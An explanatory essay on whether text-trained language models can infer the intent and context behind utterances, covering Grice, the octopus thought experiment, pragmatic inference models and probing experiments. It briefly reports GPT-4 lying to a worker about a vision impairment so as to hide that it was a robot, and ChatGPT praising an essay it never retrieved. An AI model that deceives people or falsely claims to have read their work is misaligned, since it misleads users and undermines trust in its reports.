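# Whether language models trained on text can recover the intent and context behind utterances

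## How an utterance arises and what a reader must infer

A language model is a computer system that learns to assign probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), given the text before them. It learns from an enormous body of writing, most of which people produced for a practical purpose, such as selling a car, settling a quarrel or warning the night shift about a leaking valve. The model receives only the wording. The text includes the purpose only as far as the writer spelled it out, and it leaves out most of the situation because the intended readers already knew it. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about how much of the purpose and situation a model can reconstruct from the wording.

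Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict a large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then post-train the base model on instructions, human ratings or tasks. A text-only model learns from text alone, without images, ratings or feedback from its actions. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) points out that the most capable models are no longer text-only, since post-training now routinely adds human judgments. The text-only case still matters because it isolates what the words contribute.

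### A builder shouts "Slab!"

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagined a builder and an assistant whose whole language has four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls out a word, the assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. Suppose a stranger finds one of these calls, "Slab!", written on a slip of paper. He knows the English word but cannot tell from it whether the writer wanted a slab, was warning a workmate about one overhead, or was identifying an object.

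The form of the message is the marks on the slip, the part that anyone can observe. The word's conventional meaning is what it contributes wherever it is used, roughly "flat piece of stone". The builder's communicative intent is what he wanted to convey or bring about with this particular call. Cheng and Cotterell use the same example, in which the word conventionally means a slab and the builder means "Bring me the stone slab."

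Wittgenstein was suspicious of that paraphrase. He asked why we should treat "Slab!" as a shortened "Bring me a slab" rather than treat the longer sentence as a lengthened "Slab!". The builder wants the stone, but he need not think of the longer sentence while he shouts. Wittgenstein suggested that two sentences have the same sense if they have the same use, so to recover the intent, the stranger with the slip has to find how the word is used rather than fill in missing words. "Five slabs", another of his examples, can be a report of how many are in the pile or an order to fetch them. A speaker may even use the same tone of voice for both, and then only the part the words play in the work on the site tells them apart.

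The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of communicative intent in *Meaning* (1957). On his account, to mean something by an utterance is roughly to intend it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Grice distinguished this from the sense in which spots mean measles, where the patient must have measles for the claim to be true. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake, because somebody means something by the rings.

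The recognition requirement rules out many cases. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he has not told the detective anything. In Grice's subtler case, somebody shows a husband a photograph of his wife with another man. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it by accident, whereas a drawing of the same scene would persuade him only if he thought the person who drew it was informing him and not just doodling. Most writing is like the drawing in that it works on a reader who takes someone to have meant something by it.

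Grice also distinguished what a speaker means from the speaker's further purposes. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour it is going to rain, hoping he will take in her washing along with his own. She means that it is going to rain, and her hope for the favour is not part of that meaning, though a reader may well want to know about it.

Grice held that we presume speakers intend what others normally convey by the same words, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. When in doubt, we look at the context. If a man calls for a pump at a fire, we infer that he does not want a bicycle pump. Context here means everything besides the utterance that bears on its interpretation, both the earlier text and the situation outside the text. Part of it is common ground, the things that speaker and listener take each other to know already. On the building site, the common ground includes the half-built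 wall, the pile of stones and the custom that the assistant fetches them, so one word is enough. The assistant was also trained by someone who pointed at slabs while saying "slab" and taught him what to do at the call. This connection between words and things, through perception or action, is called grounding, and the stranger with the slip may lack it.

### From the situation to the words

Cheng and Cotterell give the process a compact notation. Write C for the context, M for the communicative intent and U for the utterance, the words that somebody actually produces on one occasion. C influences M, because what people want to convey depends on the topic, on who is present and on what they are trying to do. M and C together influence U: the speaker picks words that fit the intent and leaves out what the context already makes clear. As probabilities, where P(M | C) stands for "the probability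 of M given C", this comes to:

P(C, M, U) = P(C) × P(M | C) × P(U | M, C)

On the building site, C contains a gap in the wall, M is the request for a stone to fill it, and U is "Slab!". If the builder's assistant had only started the job that morning, the builder would probably have used a much longer U to express the same M.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains in more detail where M comes from, using the belief-desire-intention model from the philosophy of action. A person has beliefs, B, about the current state of the world, and desires, D, which rank possible future states. The person forms an intention from these beliefs and desires. If the intention is to pass on information that will move somebody else to act, it is a communicative intention, and the utterance is the action that carries it out. B and D therefore give rise to M, and M gives rise to U. The builder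 believes that the gap takes a slab and wants the wall finished by dusk, so he intends the assistant to fetch one, and he shouts. In the neighbours' case, the washing belongs in D and the rain in M.

The two schemes fit together easily if B and D are what the situation has led the speaker to think and want. Because the chain includes B, a reader must allow for the speaker's beliefs being wrong. If the builder has mismeasured the gap and needs a block, he will still shout "Slab!" and mean it. His words are evidence about what he believes, but they are evidence about the wall only to the extent that his beliefs are right.

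Of all these quantities a text-only model receives U. It also receives the part of C that consists of earlier text, so that a model halfway through a letter has the first half to go on. The room, the recipient's face and last week's telephone call never reach it, and neither do B, D and M. Andreas accordingly describes the training data as samples from P(U), the distribution that results from running the whole process many times and keeping nothing but the words:

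P(U) = the sum, over every C and M, of P(C) × P(M | C) × P(U | M, C)

Everything that this sum averages away is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to explain the observed text.

Both schemes simplify. Andreas notes that moods and other states of mind also shape what people write, that some text has no particular communicative intention behind it, and that other text comes from automated processes. Cheng and Cotterell assume that speaker and listener share the same context, and they consider one utterance at a time. In practice, two people's contexts often differ, and they handle this through conversational repair, in which they ask, check and correct until both understand the same thing. A model in pretraining cannot question the people whose text it learns from, just as the stranger with the slip of paper cannot question the builder.

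### Working backwards

A reader has to run this process in reverse, from U to M. Bayes' rule gives the general form of the inference, with ∝ for "is proportional to":

P(M | U, C) ∝ P(U | M, C) × P(M | C)

An intent is credible to the extent that a person in that situation was likely to have it and, if they had it, likely to choose those words. A reader who does not know C has to weigh the contexts in which the words could have been produced. Information theory can set an upper limit on how often such a reader will be right.

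Using the formula requires an account of how speakers choose their words. One widely used account is the Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman (2012) applied to simple reference games in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. The model expresses mathematically Grice's idea that cooperative speakers say what is true and are as informative as they can be without undue effort, and that listeners rely on them to do so. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the model in three layers.

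At the bottom is a literal reader, who goes by conventional meaning and rules out only the possibilities in which the words would be false. Write L(m | u) for the probability that this reader gives to the meaning m on reading u. One layer up is a speaker who imagines that literal reader and favours the words most likely to leave him with the right belief:

S(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (log L(m | u) − cost of u))

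The cost is the effort of saying the words, and α sets how strictly the speaker chooses the best option. When α is 1 and there are no costs, she chooses each expression with probability proportional to L(m | u). The pragmatic reader, at the top level, imagines that speaker and applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each meaning by the probability that the speaker would have used these words for it.

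Schwarz works through the textbook example, exam results, in *RSA models of scalar implicature*. A teacher can say that "some" or "all" of the students passed, and she says "some". Suppose everyone already knows that at least one student passed. That leaves two possibilities, "some but not all" and "all", which we can assume are equally likely before she speaks. "Some" is conventionally true in both cases, since one can say without contradiction that some passed, indeed all of them did. The literal reader therefore gives each possibility a probability of 1/2.

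The speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that it would lead the literal reader to the truth. If all the students passed, that probability is 1 for "all" and 1/2 for "some", so she says "some" with probability 1/3. If only some passed, "all" is false, so she says "some" with probability 1. On reading "some", the pragmatic reader weighs 1/2 × 1 for "some but not all" against 1/2 × 1/3 for "all". The ratio is three to one, so the reader gives "some but not all" a probability of 3/4.

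| What happened | Literal reader, on "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic reader, on "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some but not all passed | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| All passed | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The step from "some" to "not all" is an implicature, something the speaker means without saying and the listener works out from what she did say. Researchers have since scored language models on inferences of this kind. The reader's confidence in the conclusion depends on the kind of speaker the reader has in mind. When α is 4, the speaker is much stricter and says "some" only one time in 17 when everybody passed, so the reader's probability for "not all" rises from 3/4 to 17/18.

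The inference also depends on what the teacher knew. Suppose she has marked only half the scripts. She cannot honestly say "all" even if every script so far is a pass, so she says "some" whether or not all the scripts are passes. Her choice of word then doesn't help the reader tell which is true, and the probability stays at 1/2. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that she has marked everything, the same arithmetic gives 3/5. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested this with three objects, any of which might have some property, and a speaker who had looked at one, two or all three. Participants divided 100 dollars among the possible numbers of objects with the property. They tended to read "some" as excluding "all" when the speaker had seen every object, and this inference weakened when she had seen only some of them.

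Frank and Goodman ran an even simpler experiment. They showed people small sets of objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and their bets followed the speaker rule closely (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). A second group read that a speaker had used a word such as "blue", and bet on which object she meant. A third group made the same bets after reading that the speaker had used a word they did not know. This measured how much each object stood out on its own. The third group's bets alone hardly predicted the second group's (0.19), but combined with the speaker rule, they predicted them almost perfectly (0.99, or 0.87 excluding cases in which the combined model was certain).

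The fit is impressive, but the participants chose among only a few objects in plain view, with a handful of possible words. Frank and Goodman could not calculate in advance which object would stand out, so they measured it by asking people. Someone reading a stranger's letter has no such measurement. Speakers also may not behave as the model assumes. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank present the model chiefly as a description of what listeners assume, "perhaps optimistically", about speakers, who are often egocentric, hurried and wordier than necessary.

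### What a reader has to bring

The arithmetic is easy. Most of the difficulty is in finding the quantities that go into it, which any reader, human or machine, has to supply.

One of them is a sense of what people are already likely to mean. Suppose that in this school everyone passes nine times out of ten. The pragmatic reader who hears "some" then raises the probability of "some but not all" from 1/10 to 1/4, but still thinks it more likely that everyone passed. Scontras and colleagues explicitly allow for a reader who draws the implicature but doesn't believe it. The speaker's likely purposes matter as much as the likely facts. Goodman and Frank describe an extension of the model in which the reader also infers the topic the speaker is addressing. When a mother exaggerates by saying she has told her son a thousand times to shut the gate, the topic can be her feelings alone. Other extensions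 assume the speaker wants to be kind as well as informative, which makes the polite vagueness of a reference letter easier to interpret.

A reader also has to know what else the speaker could have said. "Some" suggests "not all" only because the speaker could have said "all". In a study that Goodman and Frank describe, most five-year-olds accepted the statement that some of the horses had jumped over the fence when all three had. Yet three-year-olds show signs of drawing comparable inferences in games where the alternatives are simple objects in front of them. One explanation is that young children can do the reasoning but have not yet learned that "some" and "all" are alternatives. If so, text should supply plenty of the knowledge they lack, since the alternative expressions all occur there. But text often doesn't show what a particular writer had seen before writing.

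Then there is plain knowledge of how the world works: that fires need water, that a locked door stops people. Inverse planning shows this part of the inference clearly. It applies the same backwards reasoning to actions, on the assumption that people act fairly efficiently towards their goals. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, combined actions with words. They built small maze puzzles in which a human and a robot work together to reach one of four coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors that only a key of the same colour opens. For each gem their program computes a good joint plan, then asks how probable the instruction and the observed moves would be under that plan:

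P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan for that goal) × P(actions | plan for that goal)

In one puzzle, the human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. She could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is nearer the red door, so before anyone moves, the likely goals are the yellow and blue gems. The moves that follow show which one she wants. Across 20 such scenes, people who read the instruction initially gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for people who saw no instruction. By the end, the figures were 0.94 and 0.92. The instruction helped people identify the goal sooner, and the actions resolved most of the remaining uncertainty. The program's judgments closely matched those of people who had read the instructions, with a correlation of 0.965.

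The language model, GPT-3, only estimated how probable an instruction was, given the actions that a plan called for. A separate algorithm that knew the maze did the planning. The program's weaknesses would also show in real life, since a human who stood idle for a few extra steps could distort the inference, and the researchers had chosen by hand which actions were worth talking about.

### Representing an intent, acting on it, having one

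A detective can work out a burglar's plan without wanting to burgle, and may then use the plan to decide where to wait for him. Inferring a plan is different from using that inference, but arguments about language models often treat them as the same.

A model represents an intent if its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, contain information about what the writer wanted. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations. A model acts on the intent if that information affects what it writes next. The usual test is steering, in which researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then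 influence the text the models produce, much as a person's own state influences what the person says. The first claim can be true without the second, because information in the activations may have no effect on the output.

Andreas says he does not consider language models humanlike in general, only able to simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain what more is needed to have an intent. Communicative intentions, as they describe them, are fairly determinate, last over time, and fit with the person's other beliefs and intentions. They are often nested, as when a lecturer intends to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of intending to teach her students something. A language model will write as an ornithologist under one prompt and insist that birds are robots under another, and no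 settled set of beliefs underlies both. Millière and Buckner also consider a model that writes "She left the company in a strong position," which could mean that the company was strong or that she was. If the model has no stable intention behind the words, there may be no fact about which it meant.

Millière and Buckner do not regard the matter as closed. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 needed a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. In the reasoning that the testers had prompted it to write down, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one, and it then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This resembles an intention to deceive, in the service of a goal that humans had set. Millière and Buckner call it an anecdote, from a system that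 outsiders could not examine. Their doubts about long-term planning also concern the models of that time, and later systems could weaken those doubts. The demand for stability and coherence is harder to meet, because a model could plan for weeks towards a goal given in its prompt and still have no settled aims of its own.

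## The argument that intent cannot be learned from form alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a learner who knew no language and had only text to learn from would never find out what any of it meant, however much text was available. They argue that a text-only model is in the same position. They were writing about models such as BERT and GPT-2, which researchers and journalists had begun to describe as understanding language. Much of the later debate about meaning in language models is a reply to their paper.

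### The premises

The argument starts from a definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, then meaning is a set of pairs:

R ⊆ E × I

A pair (e, i) belongs to R if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means retrieving i, given e. The conventional meaning often does not determine the intent, as with "Slab!". When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the sitter has to work out that he should tuck a hand inside his coat.

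The next premise is that intents concern things outside language, as a request to open a window concerns the window. These things can also be abstract, such as a bank account, or imaginary, such as a world that exists only in the speaker's mind. Conventional meanings depend on something outside language too, because a sentence needs an interpretation, such as a way of checking it against a model of the world.

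A language model's training data contain only expressions, not the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that the data do not carry enough signal for a model to learn how expressions pair with intents, or even with conventional meanings.

That conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because data can be evidence about things they leave out. Training text, as samples from P(U), does not include the contexts and intents that produced it, but they may have left traces in the wording. Whether a learner can recover the contexts and intents depends on how strong those traces are. Bender and Koller argue from thought experiments, and other researchers later looked for formal proofs.

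The argument can also be read as either a claim about what "meaning" is or a prediction about how models will perform. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the proof under some mainstream definitions of "meaning". If meaning is a link between language and something that isn't language, then a system whose only contact with the world is through language has no access to it. Read this way, the argument implies nothing about how well a model will perform, and the paper criticises researchers who cite it as though it did. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) likewise observes that form-only systems fail to understand by definition. But Bender and Koller also expect a system trained only on form to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect its words to the world. A model's behaviour can be evidence against that prediction,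 though not against the definition.

### The octopus on the cable

The best-known thought experiment concerns two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They find telegraphs and exchange messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that cannot see either island, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies, and it notices that certain words occur in similar contexts. Eventually O cuts the cable and answers A's messages in B's place.

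As long as A sends only small talk, O may be able to pass as B. People exchange messages about the day's events mainly for company, so a reply only has to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B building instructions and asks how his own attempt went and what he would improve. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But it may have seen that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages about mangoes and nails, so it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this would be because she assumes that somebody meant something by the reply and supplies the meaning herself.

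Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

The bear example is a muddled test because O has two disadvantages. It has no connection between the word "bear" and actual bears, and it has never come across advice about bears, having overheard only two castaways' notes about their daily lives. B cannot see the bear either, so he would have to advise A from what he already knows about bears and sticks, and most people know about bears mainly from what others have told them or written. A language model also lacks the connection to actual bears, but its training text includes what hunters, rangers and survivors have written. The row of objects is a better test of whether O knows what "coconut" refers to, because no amount of advice about coconuts would show O which object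 is one.

Bender and Koller acknowledge that the octopus needs reasoning as well as meaning, and they add two narrower cases. In the first, developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. The model then has to run a program and give the correct output. The meaning of a program in this case is the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the second, a model learns from English text and, separately, from a very large set of unlabelled photographs. The developers then show it a new picture and ask how many of the dogs in it are jumping.

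Bender and Koller acknowledge that both tests are unfair, and they want readers to notice why. The code does not show what happens when it runs, and nothing in the data connects the word "dog" to any dog in the photographs. They add that children do not learn language from form alone either, since children and the people talking to them attend to the same things.

### More text, and the need for infinitely many replies

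Bender and Koller argue that the enormous size of modern training sets does not matter, because O can listen for as long as it likes and the Java corpus has no size limit. This follows if the data contain no information about intents. If the text contains weak traces of them, more of it could help a great deal.

They think O could not keep up the imitation without learning any meaning. People constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs".

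This is the weakest step in the argument because it assumes that memorising replies is the only alternative to learning meaning. A learner can also generalise, as a child does who learns to add without storing an answer for every pair of numbers. O generalises in the story when it reuses a reply about mangoes for a message about coconuts. A finite rule can give suitable replies to infinitely many messages, and the rules that do so best may well be those that track what A wants.

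New intents often depend on new facts, so a defender could restate the point without relying on memorisation. O cannot use any rule learnt from last year's messages to work out what washed up on A's beach this morning, but B would not know either until A told him. The restated objection is about missing context, which human readers also have to cope with.

### Programs with their results attached

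Bender and Koller concede that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from real code on GitHub, because that code includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a piece of code should produce from a given input. They call this partial grounding and say that the learner's developer must have equipped it to identify and interpret the tests.

Jin and Rinard (2023) tested a similar claim in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used part of Karel, a teaching language whose commands make a robot on a grid step forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random 8-by-8 grids. Every training example gave the five starting grids and the five resulting grids, written out as text, followed by the program. The training text therefore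 contained inputs and outputs, but not the intermediate states (where the robot stands after each command).

They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on this text, from scratch, purely to predict the next token. They then gave it five new pairs of input and output grids at a time and had it write a program, using only valid commands, to turn each input into its output. The program worked for all five pairs 92.4 per cent of the time. Memorised programs cannot account for this, because five commands allow about 12 million programs of six to ten steps, of which the training set covered at most 4 per cent, and some test problems came from programs shorter than any in training.

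Jin and Rinard also trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote each command. The probes could recover fairly accurately the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. They became more accurate over the second half of training, as the model wrote correct programs more often.

A probe, however, can compute part of its answer itself. If the activations only listed the commands so far, a powerful enough probe might learn to execute them. To test for this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped left and right. In the other, they gave every command a new effect, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to find the robot's state under the changed meanings. If the activations were only a list of commands, these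 probes should do as well as the original ones.

| Probe | Accuracy, true meanings | Left and right swapped | Every command changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The true meanings were easier to read out in every case, and in five of the six comparisons the gap reliably widened as the model got better at its task, so the activations contained more than a list. Still, the most powerful probe did nearly as well with left and right swapped, which suggests that it did much of the computation itself.

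Jin and Rinard suggest, more tentatively, that the model also encodes what it "intends" to write next, but the evidence is thin. Their best probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3 per cent accuracy, against 75.6 per cent for assuming that the state would not change. The probe did worse than that assumption when predicting one command ahead, at 79.2 per cent against 83.9.

The experiment does not contradict the Java case, because Bender and Koller ruled out sample inputs and outputs. It does undercut their condition on the unit tests, since next-token prediction was enough without anyone equipping the model to interpret the grids. But the conditions were favorable, because every program came with five correct examples in the same format, whereas real unit tests are scattered among other files.

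### How much ordinary text works like a unit test

Much ordinary writing records what someone said or wrote along with why they did so or what happened as a result. Under an online recipe, people who followed it comment that their cake came out flat. An email thread contains an ambiguous order and a later complaint that the wrong item arrived. In a novel, a guest asks the host to open a window, the host crosses the room to do it, and the narrator mentions that she only wanted him away from the desk. Each of these gives a learner some evidence about which intents go with which words.

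Bender and Koller come close to allowing that training text can contain more than form. They note that people have used the internet abbreviation "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read) to prompt a language model for a summary, and that one could regard declaring such a cue as a training signal beyond pure form. But ordinary people typed "tl;dr" above their summaries without meaning to train a model. If that use gives a learner some information about how a text relates to its summary, the premise that training data contain only form fits the stipulated Java corpus much better than it fits the web.

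Novels differ from Karel in an important way, though. The tokens that describe a Karel grid describe it completely, so the program is about nothing beyond them, whereas a sentence reporting that the host opened the window refers to something outside the text. Text of this kind can teach a learner that "It's stuffy in here" often expresses a wish for fresh air and that a considerate host responds by opening something, but it cannot by itself show the learner which part of a photograph is the window. Bender and Koller would add that the learner has only moved from form to more form, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. That objection is serious if the question is what words refer to, but it has less force if the question is what a guest wants, since a description in words can be a good answer to that.

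### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that words get their meaning from reference. People understand "justice", which points to no object, and "aphid-sized accordion", which describes something that doesn't exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one, such as a stamp printed on clear glass or sold entirely online. Roughly, something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which for a stamp include payment, letters and delivery.

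A model that has learnt these relations has therefore learnt part of the meaning, whether or not it could pick out a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They compare the model with people who lived before anyone knew that water was H₂O. Those people's concept of water already meant something, and chemistry enriched it. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar position through the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what a term refers to and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A text-only model may lack the reference and still capture something of the sense.

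Piantadosi and Hill's more important point for the octopus thought experiment is that people's concepts and purposes shape text, so its marks are not arbitrary. Physicists were able to work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. In some physical systems, researchers can reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional process from a record of just one of its dimensions. On this view, text is a similar low-dimensional projection of human thought.

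Bender and Koller also describe the castaways' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic forms, and they too think that what O learns reflects those intents. But they call recovering the intents from the forms hopeless without a way to test guesses about them, while Piantadosi and Hill call it plausible. Neither side's analogy settles the question, because the moon's motion follows one law, whereas a web corpus mixes text from millions of writers in situations that it mostly doesn't record.

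The experiments that Piantadosi and Hill cite are more persuasive. One found that a model trained on text had recovered key features of the geometry of colour space, so that its colour words were related much as people see the colours to be. In another, a few examples linking words to the world were enough for models to match their structure to the real one. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some authors have used such matches to reply directly to the octopus argument. If the words are already arranged like the things, O might need to see only a few labelled objects to identify many others, though it would still need those few.

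Piantadosi and Hill's reply helps more with conventional meaning than with a writer's intent. They consider it "probable" that large models do a form of planning as they write, and they argue that a model's output expresses a kind of meaning because it comes from structured internal states. Both claims are about the model's own intentions, and the evidence they give is indirect. They also say that models still lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words, which is close to what Bender and Koller said was missing.

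### GPT-2 meets the bear

Bender and Koller tested their bear example on GPT-2. They gave it a short story in which a man called Robinson, with only some sticks in his hands, cries for help and a survivalist begins to answer. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store, and later to give the bear all the sticks. Another had him strap the sticks to his chest, and a third began with the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks but not what the words meant. They also gave it "Three plus five equals" to continue. Its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation contained no number. They argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

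The prediction about arithmetic was soon outdated. Two years later, Piantadosi and Hill cited language models that worked through complex quantitative problems. The prediction about practical advice is harder to assess because the systems have changed in kind. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) interprets the argument as covering GPT-4 and Claude 3 as well as GPT-2. But Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they explicitly exempt systems trained further on other tasks.

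Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe two exchanges from 2025 that show why the question is difficult. The journalist Ezra Klein needed a camp for his children on two days when the usual ones were closed. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all of them real, and his children attended one. This is a strong example of connecting words to the world. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Later it praised lines that she had never written. ChatGPT's responses to Guinzburg closely resemble the octopus's reply to the catapult.

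Klein's successful exchange and Guinzburg's bad one do not test Bender and Koller's claim about form, because both systems had also learned from people's ratings during post-training, and ratings carry information about what people want. Stone and Stojnić trace the flattery to these ratings, since raters often prefer answers that agree with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that models have also become more multimodal and more often work with tools. A model trained on captioned photographs has the pairing of words and pictures that is missing from the dog example, and a model with a search engine can look up whether a camp exists.

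A fair test would use a large base model trained only on text. If such a model gave good advice about the bear, that would count against Bender and Koller's forecast, though they might not accept it as evidence of understanding. They discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no examples of translation. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but would mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who reasons this way about every success is no longer predicting what text-only models can't do, and is relying only on a definition of understanding.

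### Whether the output refers to anything

A separate dispute concerns whether the words that models produce refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from externalism, the view that a name refers through a chain of uses leading back to its bearer. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can still refer to him, having learned the name from people who used it to refer to him. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano, whereas a trail of ants that happened to spell the name would refer to nobody.

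Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that this could work at best for a narrow class of words, mainly names and terms such as "water". What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, and what "us" refers to depends on whom the speaker has in mind. They also doubt the externalist picture because they think it is people who refer, not words. They suggest saying that a model's text is *about* electrons, for example, which lets readers judge it true or false without crediting the model with referring to anything. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, defends the middle position that models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from the human practices that shaped their training text.

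Researchers also disagree about whether a model's output has any literal meaning. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that it has none, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models do not plausibly have. Stone and Stojnić think meaning requires much less. On their view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning and is true when Claude outputs it, because the social conventions of English fix what it means and no intention in the machine is needed. They point out that accusing a chatbot of inventing a quotation requires taking its words in their ordinary sense. That seems right about conventional meaning, but a system can produce a meaningful sentence without working out what anybody wanted to say, as a photocopier does when it copies a true sentence about Madrid.

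Stone and Stojnić leave aside whether Claude means anything by the sentence. Baggio and Murphy are sure it does not, but they distinguish forming a communicative intention from modelling someone else's. Mandelkern and Linzen raise the possibility that a language model could learn to model other people's intentions because doing so helps it predict the next word. This would have helped the octopus too, since it spent its time on the cable predicting B's replies, which depended on what B wanted.

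## Why predicting the next word rewards modelling the writer

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty, or loss, for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three.

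A language model is trained on text without labels for who wrote it or why. But different people continue the same sentence in different ways, so a model that can infer who is writing will have a lower prediction loss on average.

### The sum over writers

Suppose a letter to a newspaper begins, "The new ring road will". The councillor who proposed the road might write "ease" next 40% of the time, and a resident about to lose her garden only 1% of the time. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to have written the letter should give "ease" a probability of about 0.2. If the councillor wrote it and the next word is "ease", that reader's prediction loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 1.3 bits for a reader who knew the councillor was the writer.

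Write z for whatever makes one writer continue differently from another, such as beliefs, purposes or habits. The best possible prediction is then a weighted average over the kinds of writer:

p(next word | prefix) = the sum, over every z, of p(next word | prefix, z) × p(z | prefix)

The first factor is how a writer of kind z would go on. The second is how likely it is, given the text so far, that the writer is of that kind, and it comes from Bayes' rule:

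p(z | prefix) ∝ p(z) × p(prefix | z)

If the letter had opened with "I have lived in Mill Lane for forty years", the second factor would have shifted towards the resident before the letter mentioned the road. Average loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones, so no model can predict better on average than this sum. A model that ignores what the prefix reveals about the writer will do worse wherever that information would have changed the prediction.

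Training rewards a model for predicting as if it had inferred z, but the model doesn't have to compute the sum as written, because any calculation that produces the same probabilities gives the same loss. The argument therefore leaves open whether anything inside the model corresponds to z, which is a question for experiments.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas built a very small test case in which the answer is easy to check, an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, with the three types equally common and no labels showing who wrote each one. He then trained a small recurrent network on them, which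 reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.

The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by an A-type author contains only A-propositions. To predict the next proposition well, the network therefore has to track which type of author is writing.

Suppose that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, that authors draw each proposition at random, and that the first five propositions all come from set A. An A-type author always produces such a run, an O-type author does so with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, and a B-type author never does. The odds are 32 to 1 in favour of an A-type author, so an ideal reader assigns that type a probability of 32/33.

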